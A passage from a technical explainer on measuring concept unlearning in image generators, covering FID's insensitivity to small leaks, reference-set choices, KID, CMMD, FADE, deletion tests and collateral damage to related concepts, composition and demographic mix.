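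Each μ is a set's average feature list, so ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² is the squared distance between the two averages. This distance grows if, for example, the generated pictures are blurrier overall or contain more dogs than the reference pictures. Each Σ is a covariance matrix, which shows how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace term is zero when the two covariance matrices are equal, and it grows when the generated pictures vary less than the reference pictures, more than them, or in different ways.

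With a single feature the formula reduces to

FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²,

where σ is the standard deviation. FID uses nothing except averages and covariances, so two sets that agree on both score zero however much they differ otherwise.

### A leak that FID barely registers

Suppose that one feature describes every image. The permitted images form a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the forbidden images form an equally wide curve centred 10 units away. An unlearned model reproduces the permitted curve perfectly, except that 1% of its images are forbidden. Its mean is then 0.1, and its variance is 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 10² = 1.99, which makes the standard deviation 1.41. Therefore

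FID = 0.1² + (1.41 − 1)² ≈ 0.18.

A clean model whose images had all shifted by 0.42 units would get the same score, but for most concepts that shift would matter much less than the leak.

| Leak | FID against the filtered target |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0025 |
| 1% | 0.18 |
| 10% | 5.7 |

FID falls much faster than the leak does. Cutting the leak from 1% to 0.1% cuts the score by a factor of about 70, so FID is least sensitive to the small leaks that a careful developer most needs to detect. This example also overstates FID's sensitivity, because few real concepts are ten standard deviations from everything else. If the forbidden images were only two standard deviations away, a 1% leak would give an FID of about 0.0008.

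A loss of variety can even cancel out a leak in the FID. For example, a model might put 0.25% of its images at 10, another 0.25% at −10, and the rest in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.71. Its overall mean is 0 and its overall standard deviation is 1, so its FID is exactly zero. But if the images at both extremes are forbidden, the model still leaks, and its permitted images have lost almost a third of their spread.

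FID can improve even when a model still generates the concept that was supposed to be erased. In *Model Integrity when Unlearning with T2I Diffusion Models*, Schioppa, Hoogeboom and Heek (2024) trained a text-to-image model and tried to erase cats from it. The EraseDiff method improved the overall FID from 9.21 to 8.3, but a classifier still recognised a cat in 88% of the images for prompts that asked for one. Schioppa et al. suggest that FID can improve because EraseDiff also continues training on the data to be kept.

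### Which images serve as the reference

We can't interpret an FID score without knowing what the reference images are, and unlearning papers use at least five kinds. The last row of the table gives the comparison that the definition of success requires.

| Reference images | What a perfect score would mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| All training images | The model reproduces its training data, including the concept | Penalises successful removal |
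| Training images without the concept | The model reproduces the permitted training data | Counts the original model's own flaws against the unlearned one |
| A retrained model's outputs | The model behaves as if it had never seen the concept | The retrained model may still draw the concept |
| The original model's outputs | Nothing has changed | Penalises successful removal |
| The original model's outputs on retain prompts, which have nothing to do with the concept | Ordinary requests still work as before | Ignores every prompt that brings out the concept |
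| The original model's outputs, filtered | The model matches the filtered target | Depends on the detector |

In the one-feature example, suppose 10% of the original model's images are forbidden and an evaluator uses that model's unfiltered outputs as the reference. A perfectly unlearned model scores 5.7, which is worse than the untouched model's score of 0. Using training images that still include the concept also penalizes successful unlearning, as in the glasses experiment by Moon and colleagues, where part of the rise in FID may reflect the missing glasses.

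Comparing against training images with the concept removed avoids this penalty. Panda et al. and Choi et al. call this score u-FID, for "unlearned FID". On CIFAR-10, the reference is the 45,000 training photographs in the nine remaining categories. But if the original model's permitted images have an average feature of 0.5 and the photographs have an average of 0, perfect unlearning scores 0.25, and the kind of drift towards the photographs described earlier for Kong and Chaudhuri's cars improves the score.

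Some methods aim for that drift. In *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation*, Leonov, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mix a new generator's outputs with examples of the images to forget, and train the generator until the mixture matches the original model's training data. If the examples make up the same share of the mixture as they did of the training data, the generator has to supply exactly the rest. They prove that the best possible generator reproduces the retained data. u-FID is an appropriate measure for a method with that goal, but it still doesn't test whether the model matches the filtered target.

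A good (low) u-FID also doesn't show that the concept is gone. Panda and colleagues varied the strength of a term that keeps the model's weights near their original values. When they erased ships using only that term, u-FID was 13.16, the best of the six settings, but the number of ships fell by just 1.67%. A setting that removed 72% of the ships scored 24.46. Tiwary and colleagues compared ten ways of erasing the digit 4 from a GAN. The one with the best FID against the permitted training images scored 8.8 but removed only 18% of the 4s. The best version of their own method removed 96% and scored 10.2.

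Tiwary and colleagues also report Ret-FID, the FID between the outputs of the unlearned GAN and those of a GAN trained from scratch without the concept. It can rank methods quite differently. In the digit 4 experiment, two methods had almost the same FID against the training images (17.9 and 17.8), but one had a Ret-FID of 27.8 and the other 12.4. As with Heng and Soh's airplanes, models at similar distances from the real images can produce different outputs.

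Many evaluators of text-to-image models use only retain prompts, as George and colleagues do for FID. If the original model never shows the concept on those prompts, filtering would remove nothing, so its ordinary outputs are the filtered target. Comparing the unlearned model's outputs with them is then a fair test, but only for those prompts.

Evaluators who pool the images from all prompts before calculating FID can also miss images that don't match their prompts. A model that drew dogs whenever users asked for cats, and cats whenever they asked for dogs, could have an FID of zero. Calculating FID separately for each prompt would catch this, but would take thousands of images per prompt.

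Schioppa and colleagues avoid pooling by comparing images in pairs. They give the original and unlearned models the same prompt and starting noise, then measure how different the two images look using LPIPS, a perceptual distance based on neural-network features. They call the average distance the integrity metric, and lower is better. When used to erase Van Gogh's style, EraseDiff and one of the group's own methods both had an overall FID of 9.0, but their integrity scores were 0.21 and 0.08, respectively.

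The paired test is stricter than the filtered target, which specifies how often each kind of picture appears but not which noise produces it. A low score is good evidence of preservation, but a model could match the target distribution exactly and still score high because it produces the pictures from different starting noise.

To test against the filtered target itself, an evaluator needs the images described earlier, which were generated by the original model, then filtered and checked by hand. It also helps to remove the forbidden images from the unlearned model's set before measuring the distance. The concept rate already measures their share, and without them the distance depends only on whether the permitted images have the right mix.

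### Sample size, KID and CMMD

FID has a bias that depends on the number of images. Two finite samples from the same model never have exactly the same averages and covariances, and FID squares the differences, so random variation between the samples can only raise the score.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for d independent features, each following a bell curve with standard deviation 1. With n images in each set, two samples from the same distribution have an expected FID of about

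2d/n + d(d + 1)/(2n).

The 2d/n term comes from errors in the averages, and the rest comes from errors in the covariances. For 100 features, the total is about 5.3 with 1,000 images per set and 0.5 with 10,000, so a perfect model would seem to improve tenfold if the evaluator generated more images. These figures don't carry over directly to Inception's features, which are correlated and have different variances, but scores from different sample sizes are still not comparable. Even at equal sample sizes, the bias differs slightly between models because it depends on how varied their images are.

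Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which Bińkowski and colleagues introduced in 2018, largely solves this problem. It uses the same Inception features but a different comparison, called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are two images from one set, y and y′ are two from the other, and the kernel k scores how similar two images are. The formula compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets. If the sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel. Excluding pairs of an image with itself makes the estimate unbiased, and it can then be slightly negative for a perfect match. KID uses a cubic polynomial kernel, so it also captures some differences in skewness, which FID ignores.

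CMMD, which Jayasumana and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses CLIP features instead of Inception features, along with a Gaussian kernel. CLIP was trained on captioned images, so it covers a much wider range of subjects and styles than Inception, which was trained on a fixed list of object categories. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two feature distributions are identical.

Neither measure is good at finding small leaks. If a model matches the target except for a share ℓ of forbidden images, then for any kernel

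MMD²(target, model) = ℓ² · MMD²(target, forbidden images).

If 1% of the generated images are forbidden, they add to the measured distance from the target only one ten-thousandth of the distance between the forbidden and permitted images. KID and CMMD are better than FID for judging the mix of permitted images, but forbidden images should still be counted separately.

Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, use CMMD to compare images from the unlearned and original models on the same prompts. They prefer it to FID because it agrees better with human judgements and gives more stable estimates. Their general prompts are 5,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Few of these captions should lead the original model to generate an erased concept, so its images are close to the filtered target even without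 filtering.

For nudity erasure in Stable Diffusion 1.4, they report a CMMD of 1.43 for their own method, 4.05 for UCE, 6.44 for DUO, 13.94 for ESD and 139.47 for STEREO. The gap between STEREO and the others is hard to dismiss. The smaller gaps are harder to interpret without the score for two batches of the original model's own images, which would show how close 1.43 is to perfect.

### A test for whether deletion took place

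Distances such as FID and CMMD measure how far apart two sets are. A statistical test can answer a narrower question, namely which of two known models produced a given set of images. Kong and Alfeld (2022), in *Approximate Data Deletion in Generative Models*, propose such a test for a user who has asked a company to delete some training data and can see only the images its model generates. The company's model is either the original or one retrained without the data. The user draws m images and calculates the average log-likelihood ratio,

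LR = (1/m) Σ ln( p_retrained(y) / p_original(y) ).

The log-likelihood ratio log(p_retrained(x) / p_original(x)) has a positive average, KL(retrained ‖ original), over images from the retrained model and a negative average, −KL(original ‖ retrained), over images from the original. No test with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer cases than one that thresholds this ratio.

In practice the user has no retrained model, and a GAN gives no probabilities anyway. Kong and Alfeld therefore train a network to estimate the ratio between the density of the full training data and that of the data left after deletion, and use this in place of the ratio between the models. They prove that the substitution works if the learning algorithm reproduces its training distribution closely enough. They also test ASC, a statistic that uses extra samples from the original model to estimate a divergence. The likelihood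 ratio did slightly better on their synthetic data.

For an image test, Kong and Alfeld trained GANs on handwritten digits and deleted 10–40% of either the even or the odd digits. They drew 1,000 images in each of 100 repetitions. In most cases the statistic clearly separated the original GAN from the retrained one. Large deletions are a fairly easy test, though. Deleting 30% of the even digits should reduce their share from about 50% to 41%, and simply counting the even digits in 1,000 images would usually reveal the difference. Kong and Alfeld acknowledge that estimating the ratio may be hard on large modern datasets.

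If the filtered target replaces the retrained model, the ratio is known exactly. It is 1/(1 − m) for a permitted image, where m is now the original model's concept rate, and zero for a forbidden one, so the best possible test for telling the filtered target from the original is to check for the concept. In the glasses example, each face without glasses contributes ln(1/0.9), or 0.105, to the average, and a single face with glasses makes the average minus infinity.

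The main weakness of testing only two hypotheses is that it can miss other kinds of failure. The model that produces only women without glasses passes because its average is exactly 0.105, the same as the filtered target's. An evaluator needs a measure that can detect such failures, since a real unlearned model is usually neither the original nor the ideal.

### FADE and the distance to a retrained model

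FADE, short for Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence, compares the probabilities that two models assign to each other's images. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, define it for a prompt c as

FADE = E[ ln( p_R(x | c) / p_U(x | c) ) ] over images x from the retrained model

+ E[ ln( p_U(x | c) / p_R(x | c) ) ] over images x from the unlearned model,

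where R is the retrained model and U the unlearned one. This is KL(R ‖ U) + KL(U ‖ R), so swapping the two models changes nothing. FADE also treats each prompt separately, so a model that swapped cats and dogs would score badly.

A diffusion model's exact probabilities are too expensive to compute, so Cho and colleagues estimate the ratios from how well each model removes noise. They take a generated image x, add random noise ε to get a noisy version x_t, and have both models predict the noise. They repeat this at 100 noise levels t and calculate

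ln( p_R(x) / p_U(x) ) ≈ Σ γ_t · ( ‖ε − ε_U(x_t, t)‖² − ‖ε − ε_R(x_t, t)‖² ),

where ε_U and ε_R are the two predictions and γ_t is a weight that depends on the noise schedule. If the retrained model predicts the noise more accurately, the image is probably more likely under that model. Sampling error can make either half of FADE negative, which is impossible in theory, so they take absolute values before adding the halves.

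The approximation rests on two assumptions. The denoising errors determine only a bound on an image's probability, so Cho and colleagues assume that the gap between the bound and the true value is similar for both models. They also assume that the models barely differ in the final denoising step, which the formula leaves out. They justify this by pointing out that the models have the same design and mostly the same training data.

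This is reasonable for two retrained models but less so for a model modified by ESD, the method of Gandikota and colleagues. ESD trains the network to steer away from a concept, so its output for the concept's prompt no longer simply predicts the noise, and the model's bound could be much looser. That would inflate the half of FADE that uses the retrained model's images and deflate the other half, and it isn't clear how much of the error would cancel.

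The experiment uses UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of single objects drawn in 50 artistic styles. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on all of it to make the original model. They then used four methods to erase Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh, one style at a time. The retrained models learned from the same images, excluding those in any of the three styles. They measured unlearning accuracy with a classifier of artistic styles.

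| Model | Unlearning accuracy, Monet | FID, Monet | FADE, Monet | FADE, Picasso | FADE, Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second retrained model | 100% | 49.8 | 0.27 | 1.03 | 1.92 |
| Original, unchanged | 0% | 49.0 | 84.4 | 86.0 | 108.2 |
| Scissorhands (SHS) | 77% | 109.3 | 171.6 | 186.2 | 149.2 |
| ESD | 100% | 63.0 | 180.9 | 176.3 | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 74% | 60.1 | 214.6 | 213.3 | 216.9 |
| EraseDiff (EDiff) | 99% | 72.7 | 334.7 | 341.5 | 327.8 |

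All four methods moved the model further from the retrained one than it had been before unlearning, even though ESD and EraseDiff almost completely avoided Monet's style, according to the classifier. Scissorhands did worst by FID, with by far the highest score for Monet, but had the lowest FADE of the four methods. The two metrics can differ in this way because FID here describes general image quality, while FADE covers only the prompts for the erased style.

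The pictures help explain the scores. For each erased style, the retrained models, which were trained without it, drew every object in one consistent substitute style. For Monet they produced red and blue watercolours, for Picasso dark browns and blues with wavy backgrounds, and for Van Gogh a cooler blue. Models trained with different random seeds produced much the same substitutes. ESD and EraseDiff instead drew objects in no particular style. Cho and colleagues point out that this could reveal what a developer has erased, since a user who sees a plain picture only when asking for Van Gogh can guess that the style was removed.

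The consistency may simply reflect a shared starting point rather than a general tendency of models given an unknown name. The retrained models probably also started from Stable Diffusion 1.5. If so, most of what they learned came from that shared model, including whatever it had learned about Van Gogh from the web. Their training would then have left out UnlearnCanvas's version of his style, but not his paintings. Models trained from scratch with different seeds might be less consistent.

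### What a high FADE score means

The scores show that none of the four methods reproduces the behavior of these retrained models, and the gap is far too large to blame on random variation between training runs. That is a serious problem for a developer who claims that a model behaves as if it had never seen Monet. Cho and colleagues conclude more broadly that existing methods hide knowledge instead of removing it, which the scores do not establish.

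The scores don't show that the models are far from the filtered target. The classifier recognised Monet's style in essentially all of the original model's images for these prompts, so filtering them would leave almost nothing to compare with. The developer therefore has to specify what the model should draw instead. If the specification is a plain, unstyled picture, a model that meets it perfectly will score badly against a retrained model that draws red and blue watercolours. FADE is symmetric, so the retrained model would score just as badly against the specification.

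The comparison is also complicated because each unlearned model lost only one style, while the retrained models lacked all three. A model that no longer draws Monet could still substitute Van Gogh's or Picasso's style, which the retrained models could not do. Training a separate reference model for each erased style, with only that style left out of the data, would remove this difference but require more training.

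A high FADE score can also be misleading, because FADE adds up the differences across all the latent numbers that describe a picture, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses 16,384 of them at its usual resolution. If the two distributions are bell curves of equal width, a shift of about a tenth of a standard deviation in each number is enough to produce a score of 180. That shift could be an obvious change of style or a change of texture that hardly anyone would notice, so an evaluator who sees a high score should look at the pictures again.

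An evaluator could adapt half of FADE to the filtered target without retraining anything. With the same ratio of 1/(1 − m) as in the deletion test,

KL(target ‖ unlearned) = E[ ln( p_original(x) / p_unlearned(x) ) ] + ln( 1/(1 − m) ),

where the average runs over the original model's images after filtering. The same denoising errors can estimate the ratio. For the unchanged model in the glasses example the average is zero and the total is 0.105, as it should be. But even two retrained models differed by 0.27 to 1.92 in the UnlearnCanvas experiment, so the estimate may be too noisy for small differences. It should work better for detecting substantial damage to the permitted images.

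### Setting a noise floor

Since a perfect model rarely scores exactly zero, an evaluator needs to know what score it would get. When the reference is the filtered target, the reference images themselves can supply this noise floor:

1. Generate and filter twice as many reference images as there are images from the unlearned model, with the same number for every prompt.
2. Split them at random into two halves, again with the same number for every prompt in each half.
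3. Measure the distance between the halves, and repeat with many random splits to see how much it varies.
4. Measure the distance from the unlearned model's images to each half.
5. Replace 1% of one half with forbidden images that the filter removed, and see whether the distance between the halves rises above its usual range.

Both halves have to cover the same prompts. If one contained all the beach scenes and the other all the portraits, the floor would be far too high. Step 5 shows how large a leak the measure can detect.

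In the example with 100 independent features, two halves of 10,000 images each have an FID of about 0.52, which varies by about 0.01 from sample to sample. If forbidden images are 10 units away along one of the features, a 1% leak raises the score to about 0.70. The leak is obvious only when this score is compared with the floor of 0.52. A 0.1% leak adds only 0.0025, which is too small to detect given the sampling variation. With 1,000 images per half, the floor is 5.3 and varies by about 0.1, so even the 1% leak would be hard to distinguish from chance.

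When the reference is a retrained model, the floor must be measured between at least two training runs, as explained earlier, not between two halves of one model's images. Cho and colleagues did this for FADE and found a floor seven times as high for Van Gogh as for Monet, so each concept needs its own floor. Tiwary and colleagues report averages over three runs but give no Ret-FID for retraining itself. If those runs included three retrained GANs, comparing the GANs with one another would have shown how much of a Ret-FID of 5.8 was due to chance.

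Unlearning is a form of training, so its results also vary between runs. Schioppa and colleagues found that the variance in FID across three runs was at most 0.2 in one of their comparisons, so the standard deviation could be as high as about 0.45. They suggest that FID differences of up to 0.5 are usually imperceptible and differences above 1 are noticeable. Evaluators should therefore run each method several times before ranking two methods that differ by half a point.

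## Checking similar concepts and the mix of remaining images

Under the filtered target, permitted images keep their relative proportions. An overall distance between the model's outputs and the target tests this only loosely, so an evaluator should also measure specific proportions by counting images. The most useful ones concern concepts that resemble the erased one, combinations of objects and attributes, the variety of images from a single prompt, and the mix of people shown.

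On prompts where the original model never shows the erased concept, the unlearned model should behave exactly like the original, including making the same mistakes equally often, and any change is damage. On other prompts, filtering changes some proportions among the remaining images, so the evaluator has to account for that shift before counting a change as damage.

### Testing one proportion

In the glasses example, men make up half of the original model's faces but only 47.8% of the filtered target's. Suppose they make up 45% of the unlearned model's faces without glasses. Filtering out glasses accounts for 2.2 points of the five-point fall, and damage from unlearning accounts for the other 2.8. An evaluator who compared the unlearned model with the unfiltered original would wrongly count all five points as damage.

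The 2.8-point gap could also be chance. The standard error of the difference between two measured shares is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of images. With 10,000 faces from the unlearned model and 10,000 filtered reference faces, this is 0.7 points, so the true gap is probably between 1.4 and 4.2 points. With 1,000 faces in each set it is 2.2 points, and the gap could easily be zero.

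Allowing for the filter matters even more in the earlier beard example, where filtering alone lowers the share of men by 14 points.

### Concepts that resemble the erased one

Erasing one concept often damages related ones. To measure this, Amara, Humayun and colleagues built EraseBench, a benchmark of over 100 concepts, in *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025). It pairs each erased concept with others related in one of four ways: they look alike (cat and tiger), are artists with similar styles (Van Gogh and Cézanne), belong to the same category (goldfish and guppy), or are often mentioned together (lock and key). They erased one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion, using five methods, and generated ten images for each of more than ten prompts per concept. The table gives the share of images that CLIP classified as the prompted animal or object after they erased "cat".

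| Model | Cat | Tiger | Lynx | Panther | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | 94% | 84% | 100% |
| ESD | 14% | 94% | 75% | 42% | 100% |
| UCE | 47% | 90% | 69% | 68% | 100% |
| Receler | 5% | 27% | 12% | 15% | 100% |
| MACE | 7% | 86% | 69% | 45% | 100% |
| AdvUnlearn | 19% | 99% | 74% | 77% | 100% |

Receler blocked the erased cat best but also lost most of the other cats. None of the methods harmed houses, so an evaluator who tested only unrelated objects would have given Receler a perfect score for preservation.

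Across all the look-alike pairs, the share of neighbours that CLIP recognised fell from 85% to 64–66% for four of the methods. UCE kept it at 83%, but 42% of its images for the erased concept were still recognisable. The drop was larger for artists. After Receler erased one artist, recognition of similar artists fell from 69% to 23%.

Filtering could explain some of these losses, since a picture of a key may also contain a lock. Let a be the share of the original model's images that show the neighbour, and m the share that filtering removes. After filtering, the share without the neighbour is at most (1 − a)/(1 − m). For the key prompt, CLIP recognised a key in 98% of the original model's images and in 30% of the images made after Receler erased "lock". Filtering alone would have to remove over 97% of the images to raise the share without a key from 2% to 70%. Nearly all of the loss is therefore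 damage, unless the original model almost never drew a key without a lock.

Checking only whether neighbouring concepts are still recognisable also misses damage to image quality. In the tests around "cat", a model trained on human ratings scored images for freedom from visual artifacts. UCE scored 72.4 and the original model 87.7, even though CLIP still recognised most of UCE's tigers. Eleven people who compared 50 pairs of images of neighbouring concepts also found the original model's images better and less distorted than UCE's.

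### EMMA's comparison of random and similar concepts

EMMA, the benchmark by Wei and colleagues, tests whether similarity matters by measuring random and similar concepts separately. It covers 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artistic styles, seven kinds of unsafe content and 30 brand logos. Its 13 metrics fall under five dimensions:

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Erasing ability | Prompts with the concept's name, the name joined to another word, a synonym, a short description and a long description |
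| Retaining ability | Random concepts and similar concepts |
| Efficiency | Unlearning time, generation time and computing budget |
| Image quality | FID |
| Bias | Gender and ethnicity |

For each erased concept, Wei and colleagues used ChatGPT to pick the five most similar concepts in the same domain. They generated 30 images per prompt and counted those in which a classifier detected the requested concept. The next table gives the results for four of the five methods, all applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4. CA is Concept Ablation, the replacement method described earlier.

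| Model | Objects: erased when named | Objects: random kept | Objects: similar kept | Styles: random kept | Styles: similar kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.7% | 94.4% | 94.5% | 67.5% | 68.7% |
| CA | 16.5% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 39.5% | 27.7% |
| ESD | 89.7% | 87.8% | 74.6% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| UCE | 82.6% | 93.4% | 86.0% | 39.7% | 30.2% |
| MACE | 98.6% | 91.6% | 79.4% | 62.4% | 58.1% |

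The original model drew random and similar objects equally well, so the gaps in the other rows come from unlearning. MACE lost 3 points on random objects and 15 on similar ones. CA kept nearly all its objects only because it hardly erased any. With styles, unlearning made the model worse at imitating even a randomly chosen artist, which suggests the model stores artists' styles less separately than objects.

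The fifth method, FMN, was the exception. When Wei and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 2.1, it failed to erase objects but still reduced the share of random objects kept from 93% to 75% and the share of similar objects kept from 93% to 80%.

A higher retaining score doesn't always mean a model is closer to the filtered target. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew random celebrities recognisably in 79% of images, and this rose to 90% after MACE erased a different celebrity. The benchmark treats the increase as good retention, but a model that matched the target would have stayed at 79%.

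Erasing an object took 47 seconds with UCE and 14 minutes with ESD. MACE's erasing score for objects fell from 98.6% when prompts named the object to 70.5% when they described it at length without naming it.

### What an average over general prompts misses

Suppose an evaluator tests Receler's model with "cat" erased on 1,000 varied prompts, ten of which ask for a tiger, lynx or panther. On those ten, the average success rate falls from about 93% to 18%. If nothing else changes, the average over all the prompts falls by only 0.75 percentage points, which looks like noise. A pooled distance such as KID changes even less, for the same reason that it barely changes when there is a small leak.

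Published results follow the same pattern. *Beyond Text Prompts* compares methods for erasing guns from Stable Diffusion. On 10,000 general captions from COCO, Co-Erasing and UCE had almost the same FID (35.9 and 35.6). But Co-Erasing drew a recognisable camera in only 40% of the images that should have contained one, compared with 87% for UCE and 93% for the original model. Each object was probably tested on only about 60 images, judging by the percentages, but that is enough to confirm a gap this large.

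In Wei and colleagues' object tests, ESD damaged similar objects more than the other methods in the table did, but its FID against COCO photographs improved from 42.9 to 34.8.

### Predicting which concepts will suffer

If damage follows similarity, an evaluator can predict where to look. Yeats, Hannan and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge*, tested this with a tool that works in four steps:

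1. A language model lists ten concepts close to the erased one. It does this three times, and the tool merges the lists.
2. The language model ranks the merged list by closeness, three times, starting from a different random order each time. The tool averages the ranks and keeps the top ten.
3. The original and unlearned image models each generate 30 images per concept, and the KID between the two sets measures the damage.
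4. The tool calculates the Spearman correlation between closeness rank and damage. This correlation depends only on the order of the concepts, and is −1 if the closest concept suffers most, the next closest second most, and so on.

For "Formula 1 car", the correlation was negative with every unlearning method and language model tested, and stronger language models generally produced stronger correlations. This supports the idea that semantic closeness predicts damage. But the evidence for any single concept is limited, because a Spearman correlation over only ten items must be below about −0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and KID from 30 images is noisy.

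The lists also need checking by hand. For "Van Gogh style", two of the three language models ranked *The Starry Night* first. A model that has unlearned Van Gogh's style should no longer imitate his painting, so a large KID there indicates success. Items like this can produce a correlation between closeness and "damage" even if the model has preserved every permitted concept perfectly.

A language model can also miss concepts that the image model links to the erased one. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* instead uses the 100 dictionary words that CLIP places closest to each erased concept. Bananas have little in common with Pikachu except their colour, but when Pikachu was erased, the share of banana prompts that produced a banana fell from 80% to 20% with ESD and 10% with Receler. For ESD, FID on general captions rose only from 13.2 to 14.0, averaged over the erased characters and other intellectual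 property.

### Combinations of objects and attributes

A model can still draw bananas and dogs after unlearning but fail when a user asks for "a green banana and a brown dog". It may leave one out or swap their colours. If it swaps the colours, separate counts of bananas, dogs, green things and brown things would all look normal, so the evaluator has to count images that match the whole prompt.

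Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, tested 17 methods and variants for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval, two sets of prompts about the colours, shapes, positions and numbers of objects, and left out any prompts that mentioned nudity. Filtering should therefore remove almost nothing, and the scores should not change. They measured erasure on 200 prompts that tend to produce nudity.

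| Model | Nudity erased | T2I-CompBench++ mean | GenEval, two objects | FID on COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.321 | 0.351 | 17.9 |
| SPM | 59% | 0.322 | 0.323 | 18.0 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 0.324 | 0.268 | 18.2 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.321 | 0.343 | 18.3 |
| ESD | 93% | 0.287 | 0.240 | 18.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 0.203 | 0.199 | 18.5 |
| SalUn | 100% | 0.166 | 0.035 | 23.0 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 0.052 | 0.003 | 73.1 |

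FID reveals EraseDiff's collapse but barely changes for AdvUnlearn, which lost 37% of its T2I-CompBench++ score. One possible reason is that AdvUnlearn, as Amara and colleagues describe, uses COCO captions during training as examples of what to preserve. FID on COCO captions would then test the method on the same kind of prompt it was trained on.

Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that strong erasure often worsens composition. It doesn't always, since ACE erased nudity from nearly all the images and kept its mean composition score. But its score for the relative positions of objects fell by 31%, and its score for textures rose by 9%. A model that matched the filtered target would show neither change.

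Relative changes can also make a small drop look large. Several methods lost 38.5% of their GenEval score for position, but the original model scored only 0.033. These figures are consistent with a drop from 13 correct images out of 400 to 8, which could be due to chance. A test is more informative when the original model usually passes it.

Prompts that name the erased concept can also include other objects. Moon and colleagues list these other objects and ask a vision-language model whether each one appears in the generated image. The objects appeared 56% of the time with the original model and 60% with CA. They suggest that drawing the erased concept makes the original model less able to draw the other objects. If so, the filtered target would also score above 56%, and the fair comparison is between CA and the original model's filtered images.

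### Variety within a prompt

The filtered target also determines how much the images for a single prompt should vary. Many evaluations can't test this because they generate one image per caption. For example, an unlearned model might return the same image every time it gets a given prompt, with that image picked at random from the original model's outputs for the prompt. Ten requests for a tiger would then produce the same image ten times. But a set with one image per caption would look just like a set from the original model, so FID would not reveal the problem.

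There is some evidence of this kind of collapse. Komaei Koma and colleagues report that SalUn and Scissorhands defaulted to repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls, and that EraseDiff placed generic figures in the centre whatever layout the prompt specified. They saw this across different random seeds, but judged it by eye and did not measure variety.

One simple measure of the mix is the effective number of kinds, 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of a prompt's images that belong to kind i. The images can be sorted by background, for instance. Four equally common backgrounds give 4. If one background makes up 85% of the images and the other three make up 5% each, the result is about 1.4. In the glasses example, sorting by sex gives 2.0 for the filtered target and 1 for the women-only model.

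Sorting images reveals only the differences that someone thought to list, so an evaluator can also measure the average LPIPS distance, the perceptual distance described earlier, between pairs of images from the same prompt (1,225 pairs for fifty images). Both measures must be compared with the filtered original, because filtering can legitimately reduce variety. For example, erasing flamingos should remove most of the pink birds from images generated for "a bird by a lake".

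### The mix of people

Unlearning can also change who appears in images when the prompt doesn't specify. To test this, Wei and colleagues use sets of prompts that differ in one word, such as "a person", "a woman" and "a man" walking down a street with an umbrella. The gender score is

average of [ similarity(person image, man image) − similarity(person image, woman image) ].

A positive score means the images for "a person" look more like those for "a man". The ethnicity scores work the same way, comparing images for "a White person" with those for "a Black person" or "an Asian person". The gender test uses 15 sets of prompts and the ethnicity test uses 10, with 10 images per prompt. Both tests were run on models that each had one of 45 concepts erased.

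Measured with CLIP similarity, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a gender score of 0.005, and ESD's averages for the five domains ranged from 0.007 to 0.014. The paper states that ESD consistently amplifies both gender and ethnic bias, but its table supports this only for gender. ESD's scores for Black people were 0.024 to 0.028, below the original's 0.031, and its scores for Asian people were at or below the original's 0.021. CA, UCE and MACE had mixed results.

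The gender result depends on the similarity measure. Wei and colleagues repeated the test with SSIM, which compares the structure of two images. ESD's gender scores were then between 0.046 and 0.052, against 0.051 for the original, so the increase almost disappeared.

Neither version measures how many men or women the model draws. Suppose a share h of the "person" images show men, and two images of the same sex are more similar than two of different sexes by an amount g. The score is then g(2h − 1). It could rise from 0.005 to 0.014 either because the share of men rose from 55% to 64% with g fixed at 0.05, or because the share stayed at 55% and g rose to 0.14 as the model began to draw men and women more differently.

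The evaluator can answer the question directly by counting people. A person or classifier labels each image as showing a man, a woman, both, someone whose sex is unclear, or nobody. The last category matters especially when the erased concept is nudity, because some methods remove the whole person. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* therefore reports how often no recognisable person remains. The evaluator then compares each category's share with its share in the filtered original, as in the glasses example. This requires many images, because a share near 50% measured from 150 images has a margin of error of eight percentage points either way.

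The comparison should count a fall in bias as a change too. FMN's average CLIP scores were all closer to zero than those of Stable Diffusion 2.1. A developer may well want less bias, but the change still moves the model away from the filtered target.

### Choosing the test concepts in advance

Evaluators who choose neighbours after seeing the images can make almost any method look good or bad. Early evaluations had little to choose from, as *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) notes, because they often combined a few direct prompts with coarse measures on generic ones. Now that near neighbours and combinations are becoming standard, the evaluator needs a rule for picking them:

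1. Gather candidates from several sources. A language model can suggest concepts with related meanings, CLIP can find visual neighbours such as the banana, and captions can show what people mention together. Add some unrelated concepts for comparison.
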